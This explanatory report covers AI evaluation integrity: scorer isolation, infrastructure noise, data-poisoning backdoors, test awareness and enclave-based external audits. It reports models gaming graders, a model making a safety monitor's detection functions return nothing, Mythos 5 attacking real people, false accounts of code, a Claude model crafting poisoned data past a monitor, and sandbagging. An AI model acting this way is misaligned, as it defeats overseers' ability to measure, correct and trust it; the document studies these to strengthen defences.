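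Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, includes Claude's own review of the alignment assessment. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house and observed that the model tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded. The effect on its behaviour appeared modest, but Anthropic considered the trend worth watching. In a review included in the company's August risk report, Claude raised the concern that developers who know what they will measure may end up managing the measurement (thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). Such criticism is useful whoever makes it because people can check whether it is right, whereas a favourable review by the model would be much less useful.

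In April, Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low, though higher than for earlier models. In a September system card, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low instead of very low, as it had in August. It attributed the change to uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not to its models' work on their own tests.

A complete ban on AI help is probably unrealistic for a large laboratory. Axios reports that Cotra and two other outside researchers had six days to investigate the OpenAI incident, with more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts to examine. They relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the incident. They don't believe it deceived them, but they can't confirm this.

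A team can still limit what an AI-written repair to the scorer can change. It could save 2,000 answers from older models along with their scores, then run the repaired scorer on the same answers. If the repair was supposed to fix a timeout, only answers affected by the timeout should get a different score, and a person can read each one that changes. This check would miss a rule that applies only to the new model's answers, such as extra credit for a phrase that no older model uses. Somebody therefore also has to read the code, and the model under test should not make the final change before its own evaluation.

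### How separate copies drift apart

Two evaluation environments that share nothing can produce different scores because their memory limits differ. Anthropic found this when it ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Its scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability, caused up to 6% of tasks to fail.

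The benchmark specifies an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system treated that amount as both a guarantee and a strict limit, so it killed any container that went over, even for a moment. The official leaderboard's system tolerated short excesses. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares runs of the benchmark under six resource settings, with the same model, tasks and *harness*, the program that turns a model into an agent by giving it prompts and carrying out its commands. The table shows three of the settings.

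| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the specified amount | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 percentage points higher |

Extra resources, up to three times the specified amount, mostly prevented crashes in attempts that would have failed anyway. Beyond that, they helped agents solve more tasks. Infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost four. In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models first install many data-analysis tools. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory, so the limit can affect which model comes first as well as each model's score.

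Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench. It gave agents up to five times the usual memory on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each, and the score rose by 1.54 points.

A difference in resources can look like tampering. If the training side has no resource limit and the evaluation side enforces a strict one, the trusted score could be six points below the reported score without any tampering. Anthropic recommends specifying a guaranteed amount of resources for each task and a higher ceiling, set low enough that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, three times the specified amount met that condition, and Anthropic used this ceiling when it tested Opus 4.6. It also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than three points unless the configurations are documented and match.

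The harness can matter even more. In Anthropic's tests for the Opus 4.6 system card, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex scored 57.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with a standard harness and 64.7% with OpenAI's own. Changing the prompt had a much smaller effect in one case. When Anthropic told Opus 4.6 to use its tools as much as possible and write its own tests first, its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 80.8% to 81.4%.

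An environment can also stop working for some tasks. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure difficulties. Suppose a model solves 334 of the 477, or 70.0%. Its score on all 500 could be between 66.8% and 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it would solve. A second evaluator who ran all 500 could easily get a different score even if the first was honest.

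The simplest way to detect drift is to keep a fixed reference model and run it on both sides whenever either side changes its software, prompts or machines. If both the reference model and the new model score six points higher on the training side than on the evaluation side, the environments are the likely cause. If the reference model scores the same on both sides and only the new model's scores differ, tampering becomes more likely. Two reference models that behave differently would be safer than one, because Anthropic found that the size of the resource effect varied between models.

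### What a second evaluation costs

Rerunning a small photograph classifier on 1,000 images takes almost no machine time, but repeating an agent evaluation means having the agent do every task again, usually several times. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran each of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks 15 times, for a total of 1,335 attempts, in three batches at different times because conditions on the machines vary. It averaged the model's SWE-bench Verified score over 25 trials, which comes to 12,500 attempts if each trial covered all 500 problems. At ten minutes per attempt, repeating them all would take about 2,080 machine-hours.

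The repeats are necessary because agents don't perform the same way each time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified by three models. Scores based on a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even with sampling randomness set to the minimum.

Those figures give a rough idea of how many runs a comparison needs. If each side averages k runs, and a single run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% margin of error for the gap between the two averages is:

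1.96 × 1.5 × √(2/k)

| Runs on each side | Attempts on each side, with 500 problems | Margin of error for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 2,500 | 1.9 points |
| 25 | 12,500 | 0.8 points |

One run on each side would be enough to reveal an inflation of 15 points, like the photograph classifier's. Detecting an inflation of two points would take at least five runs on each side, and more for a reliable test, since 1.5 points is the low end of what Bjarnason and colleagues found.

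Few teams need to repeat everything. They can rescore the saved answers from every run, which takes little computation, and do fresh runs only for the few models they might release. They save even more computation when the agent's product is itself a model, because they can evaluate it without training it again. One agent's 84 runs in PostTrainBench could take up to 840 hours on a graphics processor, but Rank and colleagues only had to evaluate the finished models. Locking the scoring code by itself added only about 2% to the running time in Atinafu and Cohen's control runs.

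A team can also compute trusted scores less often, which leaks less information about the held-out answers, but a fault can then affect training for longer before anyone notices. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking while training Mythos Preview and went back to a checkpoint from three days earlier. If it had checked only once a month, it might have had to choose between discarding weeks of training and keeping any reward hacking the model had learned. A reasonable compromise is to use the pipeline's own score daily and compute a trusted one at fixed points, such as once a week and before release.

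Repairing the separation late can seriously disrupt evaluation and training. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models, as well as its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Earlier in the year, it had temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. That effort was much broader than evaluation, but Anthropic admits that it overlooked evaluations.

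### A minimum for a small team

A small team can get most of the protection with a second cloud account, one clean machine and a short scoring program.

| What to do | Why |
|---|---|
| Before training, move the held-out answers to an account that the training code and its agents cannot access | No metric can expose leakage that has already happened |
| Run the frozen model in a new environment without a network connection, then delete the environment | Old files cannot affect the score, and submitted code cannot send the test data out |
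| Have someone who has not read the pipeline's metric write a second one | It can expose both bugs and edits in the first |
| Have a person approve every change to the scoring code, including changes by an AI model | A plausible repair can turn failures into passes |
| Rerun a fixed reference model after each change to the environment | The team can then tell drift from tampering |
| Save both scores, the individual results and the machine settings | Without them, nobody can explain a gap later |

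If the team has time for only one of these measures, it should protect the held-out answers, because it can do the rest after training and still get a valid score. On a team of two or three, the same person may have to administer both accounts, in which case the arrangement protects against bugs and agents but not against that person.

### A stricter arrangement for a large laboratory

A large laboratory has more capable agents and more people with access, and it makes more decisions that depend on the scores. It should do everything on the small team's list and add the following.

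| What to add | Why |
|---|---|
| A separate evaluation team with its own machines, package service and credentials | A compromised training service then gives no access to the scorer |
| Virtual machines behind two independent network controls | Some agents do try to break out, and a single control can fail |
| An automatic check of the isolation before every run | Anthropic's open connections went unnoticed for months |
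| A check that every task is solvable | Agents with impossible tasks tend to look for routes outside the test |
| A rule that the model under test does not repair its own evaluation | The company would otherwise depend on the model's honesty to measure the model |
| A guaranteed amount and a ceiling for memory and processing power, the same on both sides | Resource limits alone moved scores by six points |
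| Several fresh runs of each candidate for release | One run can miss an inflation of two or three points |
| Live monitoring, with someone on call who can stop a run | Agents can do harm before anyone reads the transcripts |
| Authority for the evaluation team to delay a release | Time pressure is what led Anthropic to rely on Opus 4.6 for repairs |

The rule against self-repair will be the hardest to keep, because the newest model is often the best programmer available. When the laboratory has to make an exception, it should record which changes the model made and have an older model or another company's model review them. It should then rerun the saved answers before it accepts a score.

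## Manipulation that a correct score does not reveal

A trusted score of 80% can be correct and still mislead the people who rely on it. Even if the held-out answers stayed secret and two independent metrics agree on all 1,000 guesses, the model may have a planted behaviour that none of the test photographs triggers. It may also act differently because it recognises the test, or do badly at something nobody scored. In each case the score is correct, so a second metric would find no error.

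### Behaviour that the test never triggers

Someone who can change the training data can plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the *trigger*. Suppose an insider trains the photograph classifier to answer "cat" whenever a small white square appears in one corner. If one ordinary photograph in 10,000 has such a square, there is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 held-out photographs has one. Even if one did, it would add at most one error to the 200 the evaluators already expect.

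Developers screen training data for harmful material, but a determined writer can get past the screen. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked a Claude model to write training examples that would misalign a small research model without alerting a monitor. The monitor resembled those Anthropic uses in production, and the Claude model was allowed to practise against it. Given enough attempts, the Claude model succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

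The experiment deliberately favoured the attacker, who could practise against the monitor, much like someone who can resubmit answers to a test again and again. An outsider who never saw the monitor's verdicts would find the task harder, but an agent or employee inside the pipeline might well see them. Screening is also only one of several defences at Anthropic, so the experiment shows a gap in screening but does not show that such data would get through all the defences.

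Screening has a more basic weakness if developers check each batch of data separately, because a batch that is harmless alone can be harmful when combined with others. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told the small language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German. They had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael and kept only bare lists, so the data contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German on 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

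Clarke and colleagues trained another copy on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps as the larger dataset had required. It still produced no German, so the extra training was not the cause. They found the same pattern with other planted behaviours.

| Planted behaviour | Trigger present, poisoned data only | Trigger present, clean data added | Trigger absent, clean data added |
|---|---|---|---|
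| Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Adopting a 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% | Rare |
| Giving misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Reading other digits as a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | At most 0.3% |

The last row comes from a small image classifier and is the closest to the photograph example. The poisoned images were handwritten digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the wrong label, 7. Clarke and colleagues tested the classifier on 5, 6, 8 and 9, which they had never poisoned. The classifier would have shown almost no sign of a problem on a test set without patches.

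The increase in misaligned answers is smaller but more worrying. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming the marking of small tasks under an instruction that asked it to. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found that such instructions reduce the other misbehaviour a model picks up from learning to cheat. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, the instruction became a trigger for misaligned answers. With a normal instruction, the model gave them about as often as a model that had not been trained on the poisoned examples.

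Their explanation is that the poisoned data leaves the model with two possible causes for the behaviour. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name), so the data can't show which of them goes with German. Training tends to credit the task, which never comes up in ordinary conversation. The clean examples contain the same task without the name or the trait, and this leaves the name as the better explanation. A simple regression model gives the share of the trait that the student should show when it sees the trigger:

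L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qk))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, k is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely their tasks match, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to attach the trait to the task and to the trigger. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% when 100,000 closely matching clean ones are added. These figures are near the experiment's 0% and 72%, but Clarke and colleagues chose the constants for illustration, so the match doesn't confirm the theory. The formula also doesn't explain why a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, could learn German from enough poisoned data alone.

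This evidence comes from two small language models and one tiny classifier, using data the experimenters built for the purpose, but it still undermines one common check. A developer who trains a trial model on a suspicious batch alone and finds nothing has learned little about what the batch will do in the full mixture, so the trial should use the full mixture. Developers could also remove marks that identify the source of data, such as a template that only one source uses. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from every example in nine versions of the German experiment, the effect disappeared in all nine. They have not tested whether standardising data from real sources works as well.

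### When a model recognises the test

A model can also behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. The UK's AISI found signs of such recognition in a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

The possibility of a test came up in 96% of runs, but this doesn't show that the model concluded it was being tested or acted differently as a result. Such a high rate also makes any effect on behaviour harder to measure, because only 4% of runs are left for comparison, and those may differ in other ways. We would also need to know the rate in ordinary work. If the model suspected a test just as often there, its suspicion couldn't help it behave well only in tests.

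Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2 come a little closer to measuring behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 for test awareness. A score of 6 or more means the awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the choices changed, or even in which direction. The objection is fair, since a model that suspects a test might become more careful or might decide that nothing it does matters.

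There is some direct evidence that a model can behave better when it has signs of being tested. In peralice's experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less when its prompt mentioned a benchmark. In a separate, unfinished benchmark of situations that tempt models to cheat, it cheated in about 10% of runs, a third of the rate for Opus 5.5. But it also exploited known flaws in the grader of a programming task that peralice had not designed as a trap. Its low cheating rate may therefore depend partly on how easily it recognises a trap, though this evidence comes from only one task.

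*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI, 2026) describes the reverse problem. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated repeats of the incident, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it had said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

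Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because a model that can wrongly conclude that real people are simulated can make the same mistake after release. Good behaviour in a test that the model has recognised deserves much less weight, though even the organisations that ran the tests disagree about how much less. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, and according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test.

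This happens at more than one company. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

### How isolation gives a test away

The measures that protect a score from manipulation also make the test look different from ordinary work. An isolated environment has no open internet connection, no files from earlier projects and no messages from colleagues. Any of these absences can be a clue that the model is being tested, and together they can come close to proving it.

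An agent can estimate whether it is being tested from features of its environment that are unrelated to the task. Suppose that 1% of an agent's jobs are tests, and that the network is blocked in every test but in only 2% of real jobs. If the agent finds the network blocked, the chance that it is in a test is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02), or about 34%. If every test also starts with an empty project history, as 5% of real jobs do, and the two features are independent in real jobs, the chance rises to 91% when both are present.

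Loosening the isolation would allow the leaks and tampering it was meant to prevent. Evaluators can instead make the isolated environment more realistic, for example by copying in an old project with its full history and simulating the services an agent normally uses. Checking these additions for leaked answers takes work, and a crude simulation may itself show the agent that it is being tested.

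Making real jobs look more like the test may be easier. If half of all real jobs also ran without a network connection, a blocked network would raise the probability that a job is a test only from 1% to 2%. Developers already have good security reasons to restrict real jobs.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test. In that test, the car follows a fixed schedule of speeds in a laboratory, with its driven wheels on rollers, while instruments analyse the exhaust. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation, the software monitored steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. It ran the emission controls in full when these readings matched the official procedure, and made them less effective on the road.

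In a study published in 2014 for the International Council on Clean Transportation, researchers at West Virginia University fitted diesel cars with a portable instrument to measure emissions and drove them on ordinary roads in California. Depending on the route, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, although both had met it on rollers in a California state laboratory. The third car, a BMW X5, generally stayed at or below the limit on the road except on one hilly route, so neither the instrument nor road driving alone could explain the Volkswagens' results.

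The car's exhaust really was clean on the laboratory rollers, so a second instrument would have agreed with the first, whoever had built it. A second instrument can expose a faulty reading, but these readings were correct. The mistake was to assume that the car would run the same way outside the laboratory. A second metric has the same limitation when a model recognises that it is being tested. It can check the score given to the model's answers, but not whether the model would behave the same way outside the test.

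Volkswagen blamed the road measurements on technical issues and unexpected driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update at the end of 2014. The Californian regulator then changed its laboratory test, running one phase of the official schedule over and over, and emissions from a recalled car rose as the repetitions went on. Volkswagen admitted to the software in September 2015, after the regulators made clear they would not approve its next diesel models without an explanation.

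Such a switch is harder to find in an AI model than in these cars. Volkswagen's engineers wrote theirs on purpose, so investigators could find a rule in the code. A model may learn to tell tests from real work without anyone intending it, and what it has learned is then spread across millions of weights.

### Scores that leave out the aim

In the remaining case, the metric measures too little. Nobody has planted anything, and the model doesn't need to recognise the test. Neither isolation nor a second implementation can fix this, as Zheng and colleagues found with BenchShield.

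Suppose one version of the classifier gets 80 out of 100 photographs right in each of its ten categories. Another gets every photograph right in eight categories and none in the other two. Both score 80%. If half of a customer's photographs come from the two failed categories, the second version will be right only 50% of the time. Two teams that each wrote an accuracy metric from the same specification would both report 80% for each version. A developer, or an agent told to raise the average, could sacrifice two difficult categories to improve the rest without breaking any rule.

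Anthropic's results on a standard test of social bias show how a good score can hide a loss of accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8's bias scores were close to zero, but accuracy on the questions whose answers were in the text had fallen across recent versions, from 88% to 81% to 72%. When Opus 4.8 got one of these questions wrong, it almost always answered that the matter could not be determined. A model that always gave that answer would show no bias but would get all of these questions wrong. Anthropic regarded the trend as harmless over-caution, and could see it only because it reported accuracy as well as bias.

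In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues met a similar problem while trying to switch off backdoors by altering models' internal signals. Some of their changes damaged the models' written answers, but multiple-choice benchmarks could miss the damage because they don't measure written answers.

Metrics also often don't check whether the model describes its work honestly. In some of peralice's runs, Fable 5.2 claimed that its solution used slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference changed what the solution did. A metric that only runs the code can score the result correctly and still miss the false report.

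### Evidence from outside the score

Each case calls for different evidence, and some kinds are much stronger than others.

| Evidence | Planted behaviour | Recognised test | Missing measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied test conditions | Weak unless testers can guess something close to the trigger | Strong if the changes remove the clues | No help without a new metric |
| Monitoring after release | Can catch the behaviour once someone sets it off | Strong where real outcomes are measurable | Strong if it records what users need |
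| Examination of training data | Useful, but a clean result proves little | Little help | Little help |
| Examination of model internals | Promising but unproven | Some evidence of awareness, less of its effects | Little help |

Testers who try many plausible instructions may notice a trigger's effect without guessing the trigger exactly. When Clarke and colleagues used an instruction that resembled the trigger but did not mention cheating, about 10% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 5% for the untrained model. Testers have almost no chance of detecting an arbitrary trigger, such as one person's name, unless they already have a reason to try it.

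Audits that place a model in many different situations have caught blatant sabotage. In one transcript published by Anthropic, a model asked to repair a crashing safety monitor instead made the monitor's detection functions return empty results. Anthropic acknowledges that the work focused on overt sabotage and leaves subtler kinds, such as deliberately doing a task slightly badly, to future research.

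Monitoring after release can catch rarer misbehaviour than testing because it covers more uses. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 uses, a test of 1,000 items has less than a 10% chance of including an instance, while 30,000 monitored uses have a 95% chance. This helps only if the monitor can recognise the misbehaviour, which is often harder than measuring Volkswagen's emissions on the road, because for much of what an AI model does nobody has a right answer to compare with. An attacker may also trigger a backdoor only once, when it matters most. Even when monitoring does catch a problem, users are the first to encounter it.

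The prospects for AI monitors are also getting worse. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one advanced model reviews another's actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind that article, found that many of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

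Examining a model's internal state can reveal what its written reasoning leaves out. While training Opus 4.8, Anthropic found that in about 0.1% of episodes the model speculated in writing about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the task's intent. Readings of its internal state suggested attempts to exploit a grader in about 0.5% of episodes, though the two measures are only loosely comparable.

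Showing that such readings identify a cause is harder. Anthropic suppressed the internal signals that it associated with test awareness in Opus 4.8 and saw moderate increases in deception and in cooperation with misuse. Some of the model's good conduct may therefore have depended on believing it was in a test, but suppressing one of the meaningless control signals reduced the model's remarks about testing by roughly as much, so disturbing the model's internal signals may itself explain part of the result.

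The evidence on backdoors is no stronger. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off known backdoors in 16 models by pushing the models' internal signals in a direction built from Anthropic's published method for detecting backdoored models. This worked no better than pushing in random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who has downloaded a suspect model doesn't know the trigger. Switching a backdoor off is harder than detecting it, so the method may still have some value for detection.

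Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts as low. It lists limitations of that judgment, including that such misalignment may be harder to find, and test awareness more common, than the company believes. A developer in that position should keep looking in other ways after a clean internal examination, and should give little weight to several clean results if the model could have recognised every test that produced them.

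## Evaluation run by outside organisations

When a laboratory evaluates its own models, the same managers are responsible for both training and evaluation, however well its engineers have isolated the evaluation machines. If an outside organisation holds the test data and the metric, the developer can't edit the scoring code, drop hard examples or overwrite the result.

An outside evaluator depends on the developer for access to the model. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, independent auditors can typically use only the public interface and rarely get to examine training data or code. The developer receives every test question sent through that interface. If the developer hands over the weights instead, it risks losing its most valuable property. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that an access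 arrangement has to protect both sides. Until recently, that protection came mostly from contracts and from promises not to log the questions.

### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test in which the evaluator could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents this design as a way to keep test questions out of later training. Two organisations separately tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes independent audits, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute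 used its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

Both tests ran in a *secure enclave*, a protected environment whose memory the processor encrypts so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares the prompts and any evaluation code.
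2. One side starts the enclave on rented machines and pays for it. This side can switch the enclave off but has no other special power.
3. Each side asks the enclave for an *attestation*, a signed statement of exactly which software it is running, and checks it.
4. If necessary, each side uploads a mock model or a mock test so that the other can write compatible code.
5. Each side uploads its real files and code through an encrypted connection. It may black out secret parts of the code.
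6. Each side reviews and approves the other's code. A program checks that the blacked-out parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
7. The enclave runs the code and releases the result to one or both sides, as they have agreed.

The attestation relies on a secret that the manufacturer builds into each chip. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a checksum of the next layer before running it, and the chip signs the checksums. The evaluator supplies a fresh random number for the chip to include, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as new. If the checksums match those of the published software, the evaluator knows that a genuine chip is running that software. Somebody still has to read the software to check that it won't leak the prompts, so the sixth step matters as much as the third.

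In AVERI's test, the model's answers came out of the enclave encrypted, and AVERI decrypted them and had its own staff grade them. The attestation does not cover the metric, because the grading took place outside the enclave. Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the pilot is evidence that two organisations can complete the procedure, but not that the model is safe. It is still a clear advance on a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AISI, which used only a public model and public data, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software for both tests.

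### What the pilot leaves unproved

The main weakness is that Google was the cloud provider, owned the model under test, and ran the services that signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is safe unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude against the user. That is reassuring when neither company has a stake in the result, but Google had one.

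The pilot also fell short of the sixth step. Google's code for running Gemini contains proprietary components, and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code, which it knew when it accepted the arrangement. Outsiders also can't rebuild an identical copy of the enclave's operating system, because the build uses private signing keys. Nothing suggests that Google looked at the prompts, but the protection still depended partly on trusting Google, so the evidence doesn't fully support OpenMined's statement that Google DeepMind was unable to see them.

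An enclave also can't show that a metric is sound. If the photograph classifier's metric gave credit for near misses, the enclave would run it as written and produce a valid attestation for a score of 95%. Finding that mistake requires a second metric or a person who checks the answers. Trask and colleagues describe no second grading of AVERI's results.

The pilot also does not establish that customers use the model AVERI tested. Trask and colleagues describe no step for checking that Google's public service runs the tested weights. A developer could submit an unusually cautious version for testing, or change the released model after the test. Even with identical weights, the public service might use different instructions or filters. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in ordinary use, whatever hardware it runs on.

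### Tying a score to the model in use

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system to detect when a customer is given a different model from the one that was audited. An enclave computes checksums of the model, the test code and the test data, and signs a statement that links all three to the score. A public log stores the statement. When a customer later uses the model, a second enclave loads the weights, recomputes their checksum and stops if it doesn't match the one in the log. Each answer then comes with a signed record of the model, the prompt and the audit score. Even a legitimate update to the weights changes the checksum, so a developer would have to repeat the evaluation after every update.

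Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was slow because its enclaves had no graphics processor. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters at 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor. They report that the prototype cost 21.7 times as much as using a graphics processor, but that figure matches their results for an ordinary processor without an enclave. At their prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 on the graphics processor. They expect a version with suitable graphics processors to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

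The compression also affected the result. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU in the enclave, while the full model scored 58.9% on the GPU, though the two runs also used different context sizes. The system can prove that one model is a compressed copy of the other, but not that they perform equally well, so the enclave score applies only to the compressed model.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses *zero-knowledge proofs* instead of relying on a trusted chip. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. The developer publishes a checksum of the weights and proves, for each test item, that a model with that checksum produced the stated output. Anyone can verify the proofs without seeing the weights.

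Producing a proof takes far more computation than running the model, and a language model needs a separate proof for every token. South and colleagues demonstrated the method only on small models. To make it more practical, they suggest that the developer answer customers immediately and prove only the answers that somebody challenges. If a developer secretly used another model for 5% of its answers, 60 random challenges would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95^60). The developer could not produce a valid proof for that answer unless both models gave the same one.

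Enclaves with graphics processors add much less running time. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion parameters. Protected hardware normally adds 5% to 7% to the running time, but it added 33% to 38% when the evaluators also recorded the model's internal signals. The recording tool turns off a shortcut that lets the graphics processor replay a whole sequence of operations from one instruction. Without this shortcut, the central and graphics processors exchange many more messages, all of which the hardware has to encrypt.

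Even the 38% figure understates the slowdown, because both runs it compares lack the shortcut. In one of the tests, unprotected use took 0.445 seconds and protected use with recording took 2.168, almost five times as long. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, sells the enclaves used in the test, but their figures are less flattering than they could have been. Newer chips may not reduce the slowdown. Phala, another vendor, measured losses of 13% to 25% when running language models on Nvidia's B300, and found that the relative penalty grew from one generation of chips to the next.

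| Method | Who or what the evaluator has to trust | Link to the model in later use | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's pilot | Google, the chip manufacturers and some uninspected code | None described | Not measured; Trask and colleagues cite less than 5% |
| Attestable Audits | Amazon, which supplies the enclave | Checksum compared before each use | About 48 times the price of a graphics processor |
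| Pour Demain's test | The chip manufacturers and the enclave software | None described | 33% to 38% with internal signals recorded |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The mathematics and the proof software | Proofs on demand | One expensive proof per token |

Enclaves are the only one of these approaches that currently looks affordable for a developer's largest models, but they have weaknesses. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* says that its privacy guarantee for a similar system is subject to known weaknesses in current hardware, and Schnabl and colleagues list several published attacks on enclaves.

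### What OpenAI asks evaluators to check

An evaluator with secure access can still run a poor test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends that evaluators first state what they want to show. To measure the most a model can do, they should give it the best tools and harness a capable user would have. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest attack that a realistic opponent has the resources to mount.

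Changing only the token budget can change an evaluation's result. In an AISI test of hacking ability, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest limit. OpenAI recommends describing such a result as a lower bound.

It also asks evaluators to look for five problems in every assessment and to report what they find.

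| Problem | Usual effect on the score | What to check or report |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Too high | Which successes came from a shortcut, and the score without them |
| Contamination | Too high | Whether the model already knows the task or can find the answer online |
| Refusals | Too low | How many samples they affected |
| Broken problems | Usually too low | Wrong answer keys, missing files, unfair scoring and exposed answers |
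| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | Too low | Whether the model does worse when a high score would count against it |

METR estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model becomes unlikely to complete it. Its estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about six after human reviewers disqualified successes that came from reward hacking.

Apollo, another evaluator, checked for sandbagging by telling GPT-5.5 that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but this result is harder to interpret because in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control samples. OpenAI gives METR and Apollo access to such reasoning, which an evaluator using the public interface might never see.

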